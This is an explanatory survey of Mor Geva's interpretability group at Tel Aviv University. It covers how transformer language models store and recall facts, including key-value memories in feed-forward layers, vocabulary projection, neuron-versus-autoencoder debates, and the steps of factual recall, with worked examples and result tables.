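# Mor Geva's interpretability research group at Tel Aviv University

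## The group and the technical background to its work

Mor Geva is a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University. Her research group studies how large language models, which generate text by predicting one piece at a time, store, recall and combine facts. This work is part of interpretability, research that explains how an AI model produces its behaviour. The group does this mostly by examining the model's internal computation.

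Geva completed her doctorate at Tel Aviv University in 2022 and became a senior lecturer there (roughly an assistant professor) in 2023, according to her university staff page, *Dr. Mor Pipek*. The School of Computer Science and AI lists her under that name. She also did postdoctoral work at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and at Google DeepMind. An undated university profile, *Dr. Mor Geva*, adds a visiting post at Google Research. That post may have ended, since *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper she co-wrote on judging interpretability by its practical use, lists Tel Aviv as her only affiliation.

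Two papers that this work builds on predate the group. Both are about feed-forward layers, one of the two main components of a language model. Geva wrote the 2021 paper as part of her doctoral work. MIT's *Mor Pipek*, a profile from that year, describes her as a doctoral candidate and Allen Institute intern under Jonathan Berant, who co-authored the paper. She wrote the 2022 paper with Avi Caciularu, Kevin Ro Wang and Yoav Goldberg, also before she had a faculty post.

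Mor Geva's recent co-authors listed in the ACL Anthology include Yoav Gur-Arieh, Daniela Gottesman, Or David Shafran, Clara Haya Suslik and Amit Elhelo. Amir Globerson, Atticus Geiger, Sohee Yang, Marius Mosbach and Fazl Barez also appear repeatedly. Their current work ranges from erasing a chosen topic from a model to tracing how knowledge forms during training.

### One token's path through a transformer

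The group studies transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Given the text "The capital of France is", a transformer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic in full. It is easiest to understand by following the last token, "is".

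The model first looks up "is" in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. This vector, perhaps a few thousand numbers long, is the first hidden representation of "is". A hidden representation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. At this point, it contains no information about capitals or France.

The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The first is attention. An attention head compares the vector for "is" with the vectors for every token up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum a₁Wx₁ + a₂Wx₂ + …, where xⱼ is the vector at position j, aⱼ is that position's weight, and W is a matrix learned in training. If most of the weight falls on "France", the head adds information about France to the vector for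 "is". Each layer runs many heads in parallel. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, and in these models it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

The second step is the feed-forward layer (many papers call it an MLP), which processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function g to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

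FFN(x) = W_out g(W_in x)

The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Each neuron has an incoming vector, which sets how strongly it responds to x, and an outgoing vector, which it contributes in proportion to that response. In 2021, Geva and her co-authors named the incoming vectors keys and the outgoing vectors values. In Llama and Gemma, two model families with publicly downloadable weights, each neuron has a second incoming vector that acts as a gate (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). The division between incoming and outgoing vectors stays the same.

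Each step adds its output to the vector for "is" rather than replacing it, so the representation is a running sum, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made this view standard in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which treats the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate, so that a late layer can use what an early one added. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, so its final vector for "is" is the sum of the original embedding and 192 updates, with one attention update and one feed-forward update from each layer.

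After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an output embedding matrix E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

p = softmax(Ex)

Because x is a sum, and multiplication by E acts on each part separately, the final scores split into a contribution from the embedding, one from each attention head and one from each feed-forward layer. The split is exact only if one treats the model's rescaling of x just before the output as fixed. Under that assumption, a researcher can calculate how much any single component added to the score of "Paris".

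### Vocabulary projection and its assumption

Researchers can also multiply other vectors by E, such as a hidden representation from a middle layer, the output of one feed-forward layer, or the outgoing vector of a single neuron. This technique, called vocabulary projection, shows which tokens score highest for an internal vector, and much of Geva's work depends on it. The version for hidden representations dates to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who called it the "logit lens".

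In a simple example with three words and two-number vectors, the rows of E are (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "bread". A word's score is the first number in its row times the first number in the vector, plus the second number in its row times the second number in the vector. Suppose the vector for "is" equals (1, 0) in a middle layer, and a feed-forward layer then adds (1, 1), which gives a final vector of (2, 1).

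| Vector | Scores: Paris, Rome, bread | Probabilities after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer (1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Feed-forward update (1, 1) | 2, 1, 1 | (an update, so read the scores) |
| Final (2, 1) | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

In this reading, the middle layer's scores for Paris and Rome are equal, and both are already higher than its score for bread. The update adds most to the score for Paris, which puts it ahead of Rome.

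The projection of a neuron's outgoing vector requires no input text. When active, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

All of this assumes that the middle layers use the same space as the output, so that a direction in the vector means the same thing in both. Training does not guarantee this. The model could, for example, keep its two numbers in the opposite order until the last layer and then swap them back. Just before the swap, it would hold (1, 2) where the output needs (2, 1). Projection would then give scores of 3, 1 and 2 and put "bread" above "Rome", although the model has lost no information and will go on to rank them correctly. The ranking does not reveal the error, because multiplying any vector by E produces a ranking. If the list of top tokens is unreadable, the vector may hold nothing of interest, or it may hold something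 in other coordinates.

There are decent reasons to think the assumption is roughly right in many layers. Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers have also used these readings to find orderly patterns that would be hard to explain if the middle layers used an unrelated space. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists several, including that a model refines its prediction gradually from layer to layer and that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce the target language.

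Vocabulary projection is weakest in early layers. Patchscopes, a 2024 method that Geva developed with colleagues at Google, was partly a response to this weakness. It uses a model to describe the model's own vectors in words, and its abstract on Google Research's *Mor Geva* page lists failure in early layers and limited expressiveness among the shortcomings of vocabulary projection. Other methods convert the vectors before projecting them. The "tuned lens", one of the methods that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, learns a separate conversion for each layer. The more recent Jacobian lens derives its conversion from the model itself, by averaging over many tokens the effect of a small change in a middle layer on the final vector.

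The group chooses layers where projection is reasonable. Avrahamy and colleagues studied a Gemma model that uses the same matrix for input lookup and output, which makes projection reasonable near both the first and last layers, so they took neurons from layers 4 and 18. In a Llama model, they used only layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream aligns best with the output matrix.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran the most direct test of shared coordinates so far in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. This supports comparing neurons from different depths. It is somewhat weaker support for plain vocabulary projection, because Shone and Dunlap read the outputs through the Jacobian lens, and layers could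 share a space with one another without sharing it exactly with E.

### Reading a representation and intervening on it

Vocabulary projection and probing both show what someone can extract from a vector. In probing, a researcher trains a small separate classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden representation alone. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when it produced a large catalogue of information present in models. They also warn that the presence of information needs careful interpretation. For example, a vector may record the length of the sentence so plainly that any classifier can recover it, even though no later layer uses it.

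To find out whether a model uses something, one has to make a causal intervention, which means changing that thing and measuring how the output changes. In the three-word example, deleting the feed-forward update returns the final vector to (1, 0) and leaves Paris and Rome tied, so the update made the model score Paris above Rome, as reading the scores had suggested. In a real model, the scores and the intervention can give different results because many more layers follow the one under study. Those layers may not use an update that looks important, or may compensate for its absence.

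The group often both reads information from a model's representations and alters them to see how the model's behavior changes. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) studied whether a model's representations indicate that a passage lacks the answer to a question. They looked for a single direction in those representations that could be used to measure unanswerability. Measuring along this direction detected unanswerable questions in two open-weight models and four question-answering datasets, and it generalized to new datasets better than existing methods that used prompts or classifiers. Adding the direction to the model's representations, or removing it, controlled whether the model declined to answer, which shows that the direction does not merely accompany that decision.

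Levy and Geva (2025) also combined probes and interventions to study arithmetic. Models' wrong answers tend to contain errors in individual digits rather than cluster around the true value. The results indicated that this happens because the models represent a number digit by digit in base 10, with each digit as a position on a circle, and not as a single quantity.

Damaging almost any part of a model will change its output somehow, so an intervention is only informative if it is selective. To test whether a direction v accounts for part of what a neuron does, Avrahamy and colleagues subtract from the neuron's incoming vector w only the portion along v, which leaves w − (w·v)v if v has length one. They then check whether the neuron stops responding to the inputs associated with v and whether it still responds to its other inputs.

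Patching is the most common intervention in research on factual recall. It copies a hidden representation from one place in a computation into another. For example, a researcher might save the vector for "France" at some layer, run the model on "The capital of Italy is", and replace the vector for "Italy" with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied vector carried the information that decides between the two answers.

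A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to approximate each hidden representation x as a weighted sum of features from a large learned set, x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, with nearly all of the weights a equal to zero. Researchers hope that each feature f stands for one recognisable concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones.

By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. The method has since drawn criticism, including from Geva. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026) object that an autoencoder learns its features from scratch, with no explicit tie to the model's computational steps, and that these features often do badly in causal tests. Shone and Dunlap question the case for abandoning neurons. A neuron may respond to many unrelated inputs, but in their samples it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about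 1% of cases.

A more general worry applies to every method described so far. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found, using the standard analysis of the time, that parts of its brain predicted the emotions shown. They had not corrected for the large number of comparisons they ran. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that their own field has the same problem. Probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. The easiest such test is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and see whether the finding disappears.

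## What feed-forward layers do: key-value memories and promoted concepts

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but in 2020 most research on how transformers work internally concerned attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) set out to explain what the feed-forward layers do in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021, and later work usually cites it with that year.

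### The key-value reading

In the paper's notation, and without constant terms, the feed-forward layer described earlier is

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

The rows of K are the keys and the rows of V are the values. In the model that the team studied, f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Written out neuron by neuron, the output is a sum of the values, each multiplied by a coefficient m:

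FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

If x = (1, 2) and the three keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the dot products of x with the keys are 1, 2 and −1, so ReLU gives coefficients of 1, 2 and 0. The output is v₁ + 2v₂, and the third value contributes nothing.

A neural memory, a component that researchers had designed some years earlier for looking up stored information, has almost the same formula, with softmax in place of f:

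MN(x) = softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

In the example, the neural memory's softmax gives weights of about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. These weights must sum to 1, so a stronger match with one key reduces the weight on the others. In a feed-forward layer, each key's coefficient is independent of the other keys. Doubling x would double the first two coefficients in the feed-forward layer, but in the neural memory it would shift most of the remaining weight to the second value.

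Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already drawn this analogy in 2019 and built a model with the feed-forward parameters moved into the attention layers. The 2021 paper investigated what the memories of an ordinary transformer contain, which the 2019 experiment had not shown. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, relays a 2025 hypothesis that transformers use the looser kind of lookup because it lets them store several unrelated facts under the same keys.

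### What the memories contain

The team examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 key-value pairs. They drew ten keys at random from every layer, 160 in all, and searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings that gave each key its highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

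The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones layers 10 to 16. The team also ran a test without annotators, deleting single tokens from the top 50 examples of 1,600 keys. Deleting the last token changed the coefficients more than deleting the first, but had less effect in the upper layers, which is consistent with those keys responding more to the topic than to the last word.

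The contrast between lower and upper layers is therefore fairly well supported. The individual labels are weaker evidence, because only one student annotated each key, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. The team also did not show the students the top examples for a random vector as a control. Finally, the students saw only the 25 examples, out of a very large amount of text, that activated each key most strongly, which leaves open what the key does at ordinary strengths.

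The team used vocabulary projection to find the token each value ranked highest, then checked whether it was the actual next token in the matching key's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate climbed, reaching a peak of 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a token picked at random from the model's vocabulary of about 268,000. The effect is real, but the baseline is very easy to beat, since always guessing "the" would do far better. A few values did much better than 3.5%. One in layer 15 ranked "part" first, and "part" came next in 92% of its key's top 50 examples, such as "owing in large part".

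The team then studied how the memories combine, using 4,000 sentence beginnings the model had not seen in training. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's summed output differed from the top token of every memory in the layer. This finding is probably the most reliable of the 2021 results because it involves no human judgement, although it relies on vocabulary projection. It also limits how much researchers can learn by studying neurons one at a time. When a memory's top token did match the layer's, the target was often a common word such as "of", which suggests that the model stores a few very frequent continuations in single neurons.

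The prediction usually changed little from one layer to the next. When a feed-forward layer did change the top token, the new one was seldom the token the layer itself ranked highest. More often it was a third token, a compromise between the layer's output and the existing contents of the residual stream. Geva and colleagues guessed that the layer lowers the score of the current top token so that another candidate takes its place.

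### Promoting concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested that guess. They began with the effect of one value on one token w, whose row in the output embedding matrix is e_w. Before softmax divides by the total, the token's unnormalised probability is exp(e_w·x). Adding a value v with coefficient m turns this into

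exp(e_w·(x + mv)) = exp(e_w·x) · exp(e_w·mv)

The value multiplies token w's unnormalised probability by exp(e_w·mv). The dot product e_w·v does not depend on the input, so the value ranks the vocabulary in a fixed order. The coefficient m varies with the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. If e_w·v = 0.35 for "coffee" and m = 2, the factor is exp(0.7), or about 2.

The final probability of "coffee" may not double, because softmax divides by the total for all tokens. If the value also doubles the unnormalized probability of "tea", the two words keep the same ratio, and both become more likely relative to words with scores near zero. A value that raised every token's score equally would leave the probabilities unchanged.

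Annotators then looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each value vector and searched for concepts that at least four of those tokens shared. The team used the same Wikipedia model and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. This time they included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, as a control.

| Share of top tokens that fitted a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
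| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

The gap between real and random vectors is wider than these totals suggest. In the Wikipedia model's random vectors, the annotators found no semantic or grammatical concepts, only names, which fill much of the model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic concepts covered 24.9% of the tokens for real vectors and 4% for random ones. Concepts also appeared in every layer, whereas the 2021 match between keys and values had appeared only in the upper layers. Still, 45% of the top tokens in one model and 63% in the other matched no concept the annotators could name. Geva and her co-authors think the annotators missed some concepts because they had to judge words and fragments without context.

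To test whether the layers work by promoting tokens or by vetoing them, the team followed 2,000 examples through the Wikipedia model and a larger GPT-2. They picked out moments when the eventual answer rose to first place and stayed there, or when the leading token lost its place. For each, they recorded the scores that the layer's ten most influential values gave that token.

In GPT-2, rising tokens received a mean score of 1.3, with a highest score of 8.5. Falling tokens received a mean of 0.1, and their highest and lowest scores nearly balanced, at 4.0 and −3.6. If the layer were vetoing falling tokens, their mean should have been clearly negative, so they seem to lose mostly because the layer pushes other tokens up more. The evidence from the Wikipedia model is weaker, since mean scores were close to zero for both groups and the main difference was in the highest scores, 1.2 for rising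 tokens and 0.5 for falling ones. In the last few layers of both models, however, a small group of values pushes the leading token down strongly. Also, only differences between tokens' scores affect the softmax, so a score near zero means "no push" only if other tokens' scores also average about zero.

If values promote concepts, turning up the right ones should steer what a model writes. The team spent less than five minutes choosing ten GPT-2 values whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. They then ran 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke abusive text. The share of completions that an automatic grader marked as toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Self-debiasing, an existing method that lowers the probability of words the model associates with toxic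 text, reached 37.2% at a perplexity of 23.9. The choice of values mattered a great deal, since toxicity fell only to 52.7% when the team used the grader's ratings to choose ten non-toxic values. A person could evidently find some values with a readable and useful meaning, but this doesn't show that most values have one.

The second application was to stop the computation early, once the prediction had settled. At each layer, the team compared the ten most influential values with those from earlier examples in which the prediction had or had not settled by that point. In the Wikipedia model, this rule skipped 20% of the layers on average and matched the model's final answer 94.1% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the full hidden representation skipped 18.8% with 94.4% accuracy. The ten values were therefore about as informative as the full representation for this purpose.

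### Whether the memories are knowledge

Other researchers soon took the memory analogy further. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues argued that a few "knowledge neurons" hold a given fact, and Kevin Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. Niu, Liu and colleagues argued in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) that this account is an oversimplification at best.

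Niu and colleagues applied Dai's search method to grammar, mainly in BERT, an earlier Google model. The method traced agreement between words like "these" and their nouns to two neurons, one for the singular and one for the plural, about as precisely as it locates facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, though that word has no plural meaning and only tends to occur with plural nouns. The edits overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which partly reflect how often words occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

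This weakens Dai's claim more than Geva's. The 2021 paper described keys as detecting text patterns and values as favoring certain next tokens, and Niu and colleagues accept that neurons store interpretable patterns. Their 5.2% figure also fits the earlier finding that a layer's prediction seldom comes from one memory. The 2022 paper's introduction went further, describing the layers as memories that "encode factual and linguistic knowledge".

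Part of the disagreement is about what should count as knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect it to survive rewording, so a model that knows dentists treat toothaches should also know that they treat tooth pain. Researchers who study storage capacity use a weaker standard. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on building feed-forward layers that store facts, still treats trained layers as a place where models store facts, and cites evidence that they store them about as efficiently as theory allows.

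*MemoryLLM* (2026) instead criticizes the method for interpreting keys. Attention has already mixed in information from the context by the time a representation reaches a key, so researchers have to search through large amounts of text afterward to find out what the key detects, and the answer is indirect and hard to interpret.

### Neurons against learned features

The average of 3.6 patterns per key already suggested that single neurons mix concepts. The 2022 paper also noted that combinations of values might have meanings of their own. Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis and turned to sparse autoencoders. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether the features these autoencoders learn are better than neurons.

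Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated every neuron as a ready-made feature and ran it through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders. They did this for five models. The results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 are typical:

| Test | Autoencoder | Neurons | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a feature is active from a written description | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.679 |
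| Detecting a known concept | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.798 |

The autoencoder scores slightly higher, and keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token raises the neurons' score from 0.710 to 0.772. But the untrained model does not score much lower, so these tests do not sharply separate good units from bad ones. Neurons were clearly worse at separating features that are correlated by accident, such as gender and profession, though Ye and colleagues found those scores unstable.

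One author also judged 200 features without knowing their source. Of the 50 ordinary neurons among them, 36 had no clear pattern, as did 35 of 50 autoencoder features. Annotators in 2021 had found a pattern for every key, but their task only required a pattern shared by three of 25 examples. Neurons and autoencoder features may therefore be about equally interpretable partly because neither is very interpretable.

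Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two causally. They looked for small sets of neurons that would preserve Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs when all other feed-forward neurons were held at their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which is comparable to what autoencoder features achieve. A better way of scoring each neuron's importance accounted for part of that result. They also tested 50 questions asking for the capital of the state containing a given city. For most of these questions, changing the strength of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The low success rate that Niu and colleagues reported for neuron edits evidently does not hold for every neuron and task.

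The newest evidence concerns transcoders, wider networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with only a few features active at a time. Ye and colleagues found that 66% of one transcoder's features did not resemble any neuron even loosely, and worried that training might have introduced features that the original layer lacked. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how often each feature was active in 13 transcoders. Features that nearly copied a single neuron were a minority in each transcoder but accounted for about half of all activity in late layers. In the transcoders they retrained from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were these near-copies. The other features did little to help the transcoder match the real layer's response to small changes in its input.

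This strengthens the case for neurons, but they were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features only at their strongest activations. Across the full range, they were harder to interpret. That qualifies the 2021 study, which examined only the 25 strongest examples for each key. Neurons also miss fine detail. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the strongest example for the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the strongest example for the best neuron almost never did.

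### Grouping neurons and splitting them

Geva's own group has kept the neurons as raw material and changed how it divides them. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, published at a conference in 2026, look for groups of neurons that are active together. They record the activations of a layer's neurons on many tokens, put them in a matrix A with one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

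A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z gives the weights of the neurons in one group, and each column of Y gives the amount of every group present at one token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because the entries of Z can be negative but those of Y cannot. Since a token cannot contain a negative amount of a group, the method tends to find groups that work as recognisable parts. For example, if two neurons are active for every day of the week and a third joins them only for Sunday, the first two can form one group and the third another. The algorithm improves Z and Y in turn, and sets all but the largest weights in each group to zero. Y then shows which tokens a group responds to, and multiplying the group by the layer's value vectors gives its effect on the residual stream.

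Shafran and colleagues tested steering by amplifying one group at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". Another language model graded the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. The groups beat autoencoder features in every tested layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that needs example sentences for each concept. The groups detected concepts about as well as public autoencoders did.

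In GPT-2 Large, the team then amplified the neurons shared by all seven weekday groups and, separately, those found in only one day's group. The table shows how the model's scores changed for three of the days.

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all days | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
| Only in the Monday group | +2.0 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Only in the Saturday group | −0.2 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
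| Only in the Sunday group | −0.4 | −0.8 | +2.6 |

This suggests that one neuron may respond to several concepts because it belongs to a shared core that other neurons narrow down. However, the team extracted at most 400 groups from a layer, while public autoencoders have tens of thousands of features. Barez and colleagues note that large-scale comparisons between the two methods remain limited.

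Avrahamy and colleagues go the other way and split each neuron into parts. Their method needs no text and never runs the model, which avoids the searching that *MemoryLLM* objects to. It relies on the observation that a neuron with one clear concept gives extreme scores to a few tokens and ordinary scores to the rest. Kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, captures this. Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, the method searches for a nearby direction v that minimises

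−λ log(1 + kurtosis(Ev)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards a vocabulary projection with a few extreme scores. The rest penalises directions that point away from w, and λ sets the balance. After finding one direction, the method masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector.

As a test of the directions, a language model described each one and wrote texts to match. These texts activated the neuron significantly more than neutral ones for 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for parts derived from autoencoders. Removing a direction from the neuron's incoming weights nearly silenced the neuron on inputs associated with that direction and left its response to other inputs almost unchanged. Removing a direction from the outgoing weights cut the associated tokens by 87% to 90% when the model put the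 neuron's vector into words. This result is less surprising because the test counts the tokens that the removed direction promotes most.

The group also combined the descriptions of a neuron's parts into one description of the whole neuron, and had a language model compare it with descriptions from existing methods. The new descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against the best method based on activating examples, when tested on inputs ranked between 100th and 500th by how strongly they activated the neuron. On the top 100 inputs, they roughly tied with a simpler method that combines top examples with vocabulary projection.

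## How models recall and combine facts, and how Patchscopes reads the steps

A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so it cannot complete "Beats Music is owned by" alone. The company's name and "is owned by" are at different positions, and the model has to combine information from both at the last token before it can predict "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how this happens in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva was at Google DeepMind at the time.

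### Three steps of recall

The team studied a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Only attention moves information between tokens, so they cut chosen attention links and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. To cut a link, they set its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which reduces its weight to zero. They cut each link in several neighbouring layers at once, because information blocked in one layer could otherwise cross in the next.

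Stopping the last token from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation "is owned by", lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject does. Part of the 60% is an artefact, since these models depend heavily on the first token of any prompt, whatever that token is. When it was left unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was 40%, but the relation's effect still peaked in earlier layers than the subject's.

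By the time attention carries information from the subject to the last token, the subject's vector holds information about the subject beyond its name. When the team applied vocabulary projection at the last token of "Iron Man", the top tokens in an upper layer of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In such layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Deleting the updates from ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%, while deleting attention updates cut it by less than 30%. This enrichment has to be broad because a token's vector cannot include information from later tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", the relation comes after the name, so the vector for "Music" cannot be tailored to a question about ownership.

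In the last step, the model extracts the attribute needed to complete the prompt. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last token had the model's answer as its top-ranked word. The same was true of feed-forward layers for 31.3%. In the subject's own vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so attention was not just copying the top-ranked token. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the team found an attention head whose weights alone linked a subject token to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". Attention parameters therefore seem to store some facts too, so feed-forward layers may not be the model's only memory.

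### Selection or addition

This account suggests that the relation works like a query, which picks the right attribute out of the enriched subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something less tidy, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8B. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the relation and promote countries in general, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward layers at the last token also promote countries. Italy wins because it is the only candidate that gets support from both sides. Made-up scores show the effect:

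| Source of the scores | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads reading "country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Either row alone leaves Italy tied with a wrong answer at a probability of 0.47. The sum gives it 0.79.

Some subject heads "misfire" by promoting irrelevant facts, which is difficult to fit with clean selection. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one head still promotes "basketball". Wrong countries and other facts about the subject also rank high in the model's output. However, Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of prompts, and they found signs that the output of relation heads depends more on the subject in larger models.

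The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Both begin with an enriched subject. The 68.2% figure comes from the combined update of all the heads in a layer, so it doesn't show whether one head selects the answer or several heads make contributions that add up to it. But the additive account gives researchers less reason to expect that they will find one place where the model picks the fact.

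### Other models, and single neurons for entities

GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models with similar designs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from four families. They added noise to the subject so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored the clean output of one component at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. In most GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers mattered most at the last subject token. In Alibaba's Qwen models and the DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention layers had an unusually large effect.

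Their second test points to the opposite conclusion. Returning only the most influential feed-forward layers to their noisy state reduced the effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B by 84%, while doing the same with attention layers reduced it by 8%. Choe and colleagues think attention can route information around a blocked layer. In a third test, they deleted the outputs of five consecutive layers, and removing early attention did substantial damage in Qwen. Together, the results suggest that Qwen models use both components to enrich the subject. Model family may not explain the difference, because removing early attention also clearly harmed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. These results don't count against the extraction step, since all three tests concern the subject token.

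Feed-forward neurons certainly matter in at least one Qwen model. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, with Geva as last author, looked for "entity cells", single neurons that give access to what a model knows about one person, place or thing. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They ran varied prompts about each of 200 well-known entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron they measured the activation z at the entity's last token, in standard deviations from its usual level, and scored the neuron by

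S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron that averages 10 scores 50 if its spread is 2, but only 10 if its spread is 10. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of entities.

They then multiplied a neuron's activation by negative numbers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Multiplying by −3 reverses the sign of a neuron's activation and triples its size, rather than switching the neuron off as zero would. The test therefore shows that the neuron can block recall, but not that recall normally depends on it.

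In the reverse experiment, the team replaced the entity's name with "X", gave X an average entity's vector, and activated the original entity's neuron. The right answer then appeared among the model's top five tokens for 63.3% of the 109 questions it could answer with the name present. With another entity's neuron, the rate was 1.8%. The team chose the best activation strength for each entity from nine options, so 63.3% is somewhat optimistic.

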